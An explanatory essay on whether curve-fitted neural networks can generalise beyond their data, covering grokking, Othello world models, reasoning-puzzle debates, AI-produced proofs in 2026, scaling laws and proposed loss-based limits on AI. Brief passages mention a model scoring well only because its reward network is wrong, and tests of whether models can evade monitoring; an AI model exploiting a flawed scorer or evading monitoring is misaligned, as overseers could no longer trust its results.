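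François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, describes deep learning models as "big parametric curves fitted to large datasets" in *The future of AI*, a chapter of his deep-learning textbook (Manning). That structure makes them easy to train and lets them improve as the models and datasets grow. In his view, it also explains why they struggle with novelty, react to small changes in wording and have trouble learning programs that generalize.

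Gary Marcus had made a similar case in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), when most deep learning systems classified images, recognised speech or translated text. He argued that networks generalise well between known examples and badly beyond them. One of his examples, from the 1990s, is a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. A person shown the same examples copies 1011 correctly, but the network changes the last digit to 0 because every training example ended in 0.

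### A perfect fit that fails

A polynomial shows the problem in its simplest form. Take the first few powers of two: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The polynomial

y = (x⁴ − 2x³ + 11x² + 14x + 24) / 24

passes through all five points exactly. Between them it is excellent, but beyond them it soon fails.

| x | True value, 2^x | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.657 | 5.648 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
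| 10 | 1,024 | 386 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 6,196 |

The choice of formula matters as well as the distance from the data. Someone who fitted y = ab^x to the same five points would get a = 1 and b = 2, and would be right at every x. Both formulas match the data perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer either one. Researchers call a learner's preference among formulas that fit equally well its inductive bias. Whether a fitted model works outside its data depends on whether the learner's bias favors the right kind of formula.

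Predicting between known points is interpolation, and predicting beyond them is extrapolation. With one input, the boundary is clear. With two inputs, the boundary is like a rubber band stretched around the data points, and everything inside it counts as interpolation. Mathematicians call the region inside the band the convex hull, and the definition works in any number of dimensions.

In high dimensions, however, almost no new examples fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose that each of 1,000 training examples consists of 1,000 independent measurements. A new example has a 99.8% chance of falling within the known range on any one measurement, but only a 14% chance of doing so on all of them. Its chance of falling inside the convex hull is even lower, because the hull is smaller than the region defined by those ranges. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*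 (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. A new point is likely to land inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 50 for 20 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100.

They found the same pattern in photographs. When they described each image by 10 of the numbers inside a trained network, 90% of new images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. They concluded that models already in use extrapolate nearly all the time, often very successfully.

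Bonnasse-Gahot disagreed in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022). He examined the last hidden layer of typical networks and found most of the test examples inside the hull. He also found that a network's accuracy depended more on how close an example was to the training data than on whether it fell inside the hull. So whether a case counts as "extrapolation" in this sense is a poor guide to whether a model will be right. Looking at the formula the network has learned is more informative.

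### A network that invented a method of addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the formula inside a small network. The network's task was addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 gives 17 (130 − 113). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 60 comes after 59.

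The trained network adds a and b in four steps:

1. It turns each number into an angle, 2πk/113 times the number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The whole number k sets how many times the angles go round the circle as the number runs from 0 to 112.
2. It combines the two angles with the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for the sine. This gives the angle of a + b. A sum above 112 simply goes past a full turn, so the network never has to subtract 113.
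3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of c. The cosine is 1 if c is right.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For 60 + 70 with k = 14, the right answer, 17, scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998. When all five waves are added with equal weight, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only 1.4.

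To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five waves made the network perform much worse. Removing everything except the five waves reduced its loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful.

In the first 1,400 rounds of training, the network memorised the pairs it had seen and failed on the others, as sceptics expect. Over the next 8,000 rounds, its results on new pairs barely changed while the trigonometric method gradually formed inside it. The network then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100%. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights towards zero during training, drove the change because the method needs smaller weights than a memorised table does. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network never got past memorising. The table and the method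 fit the training pairs equally well, so the preference for the method is an inductive bias.

No example contained a sine or an angle, so fitting can produce a procedure that is nowhere in the data. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews cases in which other settings led to different circuits. Trigonometry does turn up elsewhere, though. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a model that generates images of the answers also relied on it. But these tasks are very small. Every number from 0 to 112 appeared in training, so the network filled in the missing 70% of a finite table without ever having to handle a new number.

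### A board that nobody showed the model

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, in order, without the rules, the disc colours or a picture of the board.

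The model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this. There are four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game that began with one of them from the training data, the model still made illegal moves in those games only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes, small networks that predict a fact from another network's internal numbers. The best probe got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained model. But a probe might pick up information that the model doesn't use, so Li and colleagues altered the internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. On average, the predictions differed from the legal moves on the new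 board by 2.68 moves without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The method worked at least as well for boards that no legal game could reach, where the error fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model could apply what it had learned to positions that could not have been in its training data.

Later work strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black or white, in a form simple enough to change by adding and subtracting lists of numbers. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models all learned the board's layout.

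### Planets without gravity

A model can represent the Othello board internally and still make little use of it in a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and training a model further on a few labelled games. Two games that reach the same board should then get the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a model that had already learned Othello scored 0.70, and one that had learned nothing beforehand scored 0.71. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the models often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one, and the original training had only rewarded getting those moves right.

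In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton then found the force behind the ellipses, and his law also covers moons, tides and cannonballs. In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model trained to predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, would arrive at Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in systems it had not seen.

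The researchers then trained the same model a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's formula multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One depended on a single mass and left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

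*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the data. They had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added some noise in training so that small errors would not build up.

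When the model could see 100 past positions, it learned to describe orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. A probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's internal numbers almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When the model could see only the latest two positions, the probe read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions give a planet's place and velocity, which is all that Newton's law needs, but they are too few to trace an ellipse.

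This result partly answers the claim that such networks can't find the law. The version with the longer history predicted better, so selecting for lower loss would have picked the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one. Accurate prediction is therefore poor evidence that a model has found the law behind its data. People who already knew Newton's law limited the other version to two positions and knew which quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues also tested only whether the force was present inside the model, not whether the model would use it in a new task, which is where the earlier model had failed.

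### Puzzles that became too long

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple described what looked like a more general limit. They tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and took 25 samples from each model at each size.

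One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves, and nearly always failed with eight or more, which take at least 255. Every model's accuracy collapsed in this way on every puzzle at some size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help.

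Critics objected to the design. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of these puzzles had no solution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models succeeded on a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi when asked to write a program that prints the moves. The full solution has 32,767 moves, so Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens left fewer than two tokens per move. The program took fewer than 5,000 tokens in total.

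A small, steady error rate can also cause a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 31 moves without a mistake in 73% of attempts, 255 moves in 8%, and 1,023 moves almost never. A person doing the puzzle in their head would show a similar drop.

Neither reply explains all the results. A solution with 255 moves fits easily within the limit, and a steady error rate doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 discs but after more than 100 with 10. Claude also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that this puzzle was rarer on the web. So the models of early 2025 depended on familiar material and carried out long procedures unreliably. The experiment is much weaker evidence that they could not reason, since they could write a correct general program for the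 Tower of Hanoi.

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure more directly how well a solver handles new problems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0% on the first version in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, but the scored tasks were not among them. The organisers responded with harder versions. In his chapter, Chollet calls the new period the "test-time adaptation era", because models had begun to adapt to each problem while solving it instead of relying only on what they had stored. The jump from 5% to 76% shows that fitted models can handle rules they have not met, though not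 that they learn a new rule as efficiently as people do.

### New theorems

Somebody already knows the answers to puzzles, so the strongest evidence against the objection comes from mathematics, where AI systems proved several major results in autumn 2026 that nobody had been able to prove.

One concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up a vast number of products and still differ only in their signs. A shortcut computes the determinant of a 20-by-20 table in only a few thousand operations. For the permanent, the work in even the best known method keeps doubling as the table grows, as Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.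 His conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

Anthropic released a proof on 23 November. An internal research version of Claude found it, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation (Faisal, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, 2026). OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean. For more than 40 years, nobody had shown that the permanent of an m-by-m table needs more than roughly m² log m operations, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). The new proofs show that the number of operations needed exceeds every fixed power of m as m grows.

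Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. The overlap suggests that some of the ideas were already in the literature. But Tom Gur, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told New Scientist that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques.

The next day OpenAI released a proof about multiplying tables of numbers. The school method for two n-by-n tables takes about n³ multiplications, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's system proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The company had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it again. The November paper added a proof that no method can do better, with the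 exponent formalised in Lean. Many experts had expected the answer to be 2, and a system that could only repeat or average human writing would have been more likely to give that answer.

The most famous of the results is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It limits the error in a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

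On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. By his account, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument (MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people had ever written in the language. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had accepted every step (Williams' *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026)).

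A program like Lean confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier ones. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to confirm that the final statement is the one they meant to prove. This is a far smaller job than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions are short compared with 17 million lines.

Both the Riemann proof and the VP ≠ VNP proof show that a fitted model can supply steps that nobody had written down, but the Riemann proof shows less about what a model can do alone because Alpöge contributed to it. Every proof recombines known ideas in a broad sense, since it reaches its conclusion from accepted starting points by accepted steps. A sceptic can say that the models did only this, but if recombination in this sense can settle the Riemann hypothesis, being restricted to it does not limit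 a model much.

### Where the new information comes from

If the training text doesn't contain a proof, the information in the proof has to come from somewhere else. An early example is AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. The search tries out those moves, the replies to them and so on, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won the game. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. By its 60,000th training step, AlphaZero had reinvented much of human opening theory, according to research that Nanda and colleagues cite.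 In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time.

The rules of chess are short, but they determine the result of every possible line of play, and nobody has written most of those results down. Search works out some of them, and fitting a model to them stores what they have in common. AlphaZero was therefore fitting a curve throughout its training, but the data got better as its play improved.

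Training with verifiable rewards applies the same process to mathematics and programming, with a proof checker or a set of tests replacing the rules of the game. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The checker can verify a proof without being given the answer in advance, so training on the successful attempt can give the model knowledge that its teachers never had.

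The process stalls if success is too rare. If a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of solving a problem, every attempt fails, all of them score the same, and training has nothing to reinforce. Developers then have to start with easier problems or break the hard one into parts the model can sometimes solve.

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that such training only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. They compared models before and after training by whether at least one of many attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts, a model that is right 2% of the time looks almost as good as one that is always right, because it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The trained models lost most of their advantage by this measure. Shojaee and colleagues found the same on a standard set of mathematics problems, but on puzzles of medium difficulty the models that reasoned at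 length kept a clear lead.

Even where Yue and colleagues are right, the gain in reliability matters. A model that gets each step of a 50-step proof right half the time would need about a quadrillion attempts to complete it without a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would need about 13. Training that only improved the single steps would still make the whole proof feasible for the first time.

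### Where automatic checking runs out

Being able to check results automatically is not always enough to take a model beyond existing knowledge. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and its rank measures how rich it is in solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. Mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a limit. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). Anyone with a computer can check such a record. But the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006 and didn't settle whether ranks have a limit, so they were much closer to working through what people already know.

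Progress is also slower on tasks that no program can check, such as the evaluations that METR asked models to design. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Training methods help to explain the gap. Where there is no checker, the score often comes from a network fitted to people's judgements, and this network is reliable only near the examples they judged. As the model improves its score, its answers become less like those examples, and some may score well only because the scoring network is wrong about them. Chollet's objection therefore applies more strongly to the scoring network than to the model. A chess program can become far better than its builders because the rules remain correct at any level of play, but a model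 that learns to write philosophy from a scoring network has no such guide once it surpasses the people who supplied the judgements.

People also disagree about how much the checkable successes are worth. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it, which is the real aim. They also argued that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

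The Riemann proof, which came two months later, is an extreme example. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they have learned little about why. A human proof would probably have given them methods to use on other problems.

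This is a serious loss for mathematicians, but it doesn't show that fitted models can't go beyond human knowledge. It also matters less when another program builds on the result. The program can use a theorem that Lean has checked without anyone understanding the proof, and it can search those 17 million lines for reusable parts more easily than a person can.

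## Does a better fit make a more intelligent machine?

Developers invested in larger models years before any model proved a new theorem. A language model's loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve as the model gets more parameters (weights), text and computing power. New abilities kept appearing as the loss fell. People who expect an intelligence explosion often conclude that a close enough fit to human text amounts to intelligence. Sceptics point out that the curve flattens out.

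### The formula for loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the first influential ones for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When data were plentiful, a model ten times as large had about 16% lower loss, and this held across a very wide range of sizes. The network's exact shape made little difference. Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for larger models rather than for more text.

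That advice was mistaken. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had seen only 300 billion tokens, although the two took about the same amount of computing. One version of their formula is

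L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A larger N or D shrinks its own term, but the constant 1.69 stays however large both become. It stands for the part of a text that no model could predict, such as which of two equally good words the writer happened to pick.

The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would have a loss of 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so lowering the loss by this 0.12 takes a hundred times as much computing, 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 5.9 × 10²³.

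Perplexity expresses the same measurement as a number of choices. It is e raised to the loss, so Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also calls the loss log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Using a hundred times the computing lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which lowers the perplexity from about 7 to about 6.1.

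Later researchers corrected both sets of laws. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song showed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) that the 2020 advice was wrong largely because Kaplan's team used small models and did not count all their parameters. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed Hoffmann's data from a chart and found that the published formula fit the data poorly. Their corrected formula has a floor of 1.82, and gives 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the larger model. The 1.81 in the example is therefore slightly below the lowest loss the corrected formula allows. Loss still falls smoothly under this formula, but the floor is an extrapolation, and a modest change in the fit changes it substantially.

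### What a small gain can hide

A sceptic would take these numbers as a sign that the method is nearing its limit. By Hoffmann's formula, the first hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.12, the next by 0.06 and the one after that by 0.03. Each increase roughly halves the distance to a floor that depends on human writing, so a model that reached the floor would perfectly imitate the people who wrote the text.

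Proponents reply that a model can get much better at reasoning while its loss barely falls, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens take little reasoning to predict. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example in 2023 of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer near the end. Predicting that name well requires following the plot. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on this kind of reasoning, and that a model goes from guessing evenly among ten suspects to giving the right one a probability of 90%. Its loss on that token falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.002.

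In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, while the full version, with 175 billion parameters, almost never failed. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later trained models of several sizes on the same data and found, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), that models with equal loss did about equally well on tests, whatever their size. On some tests, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved steadily.

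The floor need not limit a model's ability either. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model has to factorise the product, which is far harder. Perfect prediction would require this ability, but training may not produce it, because such tokens are rare and failing on all of them adds very little to a network's loss.

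The detective example also counts against the proponents. If a great advance in reasoning can change the loss only in the third decimal place, forecasting the loss is not enough to forecast what the model will be able to do. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Yet when OpenAI published its later losses, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

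### The Bitter Lesson and the return of research

The best-known argument for scale is older than the scaling laws. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build human knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but general methods that could use more and more computing eventually did better. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning.

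Sutton's essay doesn't mention large language models, though many people read it as an endorsement of making them ever larger. In a 2025 interview, he doubted that they were a good example of his lesson, because they learn from human text, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The lesson also leaves room for ideas such as Hoffmann's recipe, which produced a better model with the same amount of computing.

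In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was beginning again. He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything. His main concern was that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

Internal data that OpenAI published a year later support part of his diagnosis. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase, measured before any reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). (These are lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the two scales aren't comparable.)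 GPT-5.2, nearly three years after GPT-4, had a barely lower loss. As Don't Worry About the Vase points out, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

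The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem around March and then applied two years of accumulated research to larger runs in quick succession. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, the average fall is only about 0.06 a year. At that rate, reaching 0.70 would take another year. This explanation fits OpenAI's history well, but it applies to one company. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's curve also drops sharply at its latest point, an internal model from November that scores well above its best public model.

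The measurement also has problems. The sample of code is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If each token holds 10% more text, a loss of 0.90 becomes 0.99 although the model is no worse, a larger difference than the whole gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The switch could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it came too early to explain a sudden fall in 2026.

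So Sutskever was right that scale alone was no longer improving models much, at least at OpenAI, but people who concluded that pretraining could bring no further gains were wrong. His claim about a hundredfold increase remains untested, because the gains of 2026 came from larger runs combined with two years of new research.

### Two newer ways to spend computing

While pretraining stalled, developers scaled up reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer when answering. The two methods work together because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well.

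The combination had a large effect. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the results of many AI tests on one scale, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on conditions like these, which may be why.

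Each kind of computing brings diminishing returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, found that a model's success rate follows an S-curve as training continues. In the simplest version of such a curve, if a certain amount of computing brings half of the possible improvement, ten times as much brings 91% and a hundred times as much brings 99%. Larger models and some changes in method raised the curve's ceiling. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on the pretrained model it starts from. Raschka similarly argues that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

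Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that raising a model's score on a typical test from 20% to 80% took either a hundred times as much computing per answer or ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford such increases in reinforcement learning at first because it was a tiny part of the budget. Using ten times as much adds 9% to the cost of training when reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of that cost, but multiplies the cost by 5.5 when it accounts for half.

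*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the faster growth of METR's time horizons might be a single boost that moved the trend forward by less than a year, because reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in scale by the time of xAI's Grok 4, in mid-2025. Time horizons have since grown faster still. Spending on reinforcement learning did become harder to multiply, but developers found other improvements, including better pretraining in 2026.

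Unlike extra training, extra computing per answer has to be paid for every time. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 needed about 170 times as much computing to halve its failures. If all recent progress were like that, AI would be getting less affordable as it got more capable. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues otherwise, and a reader's comment on it suggests comparing how fast costs and time horizons double. Suppose the horizon grows from one hour of human work to eight. If a successful run then costs eight times as much, the AI's cost relative to a person's wages hasn't changed. If it costs 64 times as much, the AI has become eight times as expensive for the same amount of human work.

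### The dispute over perplexity

During a public debate about safety in late 2026, the leading AI companies argued about whether fit measures intelligence. Pachocki's essay of 22 November proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He thinks intelligence comes from training a "compressor", and that the techniques developers add later are ways of harnessing it. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely tokens need only short codes. In the worked example, the model with a loss of 1.81 would compress text about 6% more than the one with a loss of 1.94.

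Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses there on 4 December and called loss an excellent research tool, but he objected to using it for a limit because it ignores reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

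| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to put a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound, so a model with a high loss may still be very capable.

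Companies could also work around a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's concern that a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better training methods. Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

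The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pachocki had asked for other measurements alongside loss, and he acknowledged that longer reasoning does not improve a model's perplexity. Loss still mattered in Kaplan's figures, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o even though it came before OpenAI applied heavy reinforcement learning to its main models. The capability score has weaknesses too. Its points do not represent equal amounts of intelligence, and many of its tests have checkable answers, which favours models trained on such problems.

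Even so, the figures are evidence against the claim that a language model is only as good as its fit to human text. If that were true, GPT-4o and o3 would be about equally capable. The figures are equally strong evidence against treating a falling loss curve as a measure of rising intelligence, and so against dating a singularity by extending such a curve. Perplexity measures the quality of the pretrained model that later training builds on. Pachocki links a loss of 0.76 to new mathematics, but the models that reached this level had also had far more reinforcement learning than their predecessors, so the lower loss may not be the only cause.

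### Data, power and money

The larger model in the worked example has 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens. Another hundredfold increase in computing would mean 7 trillion parameters, 140 trillion tokens and 5.9 × 10²⁷ operations, and would lower the loss to about 1.75.

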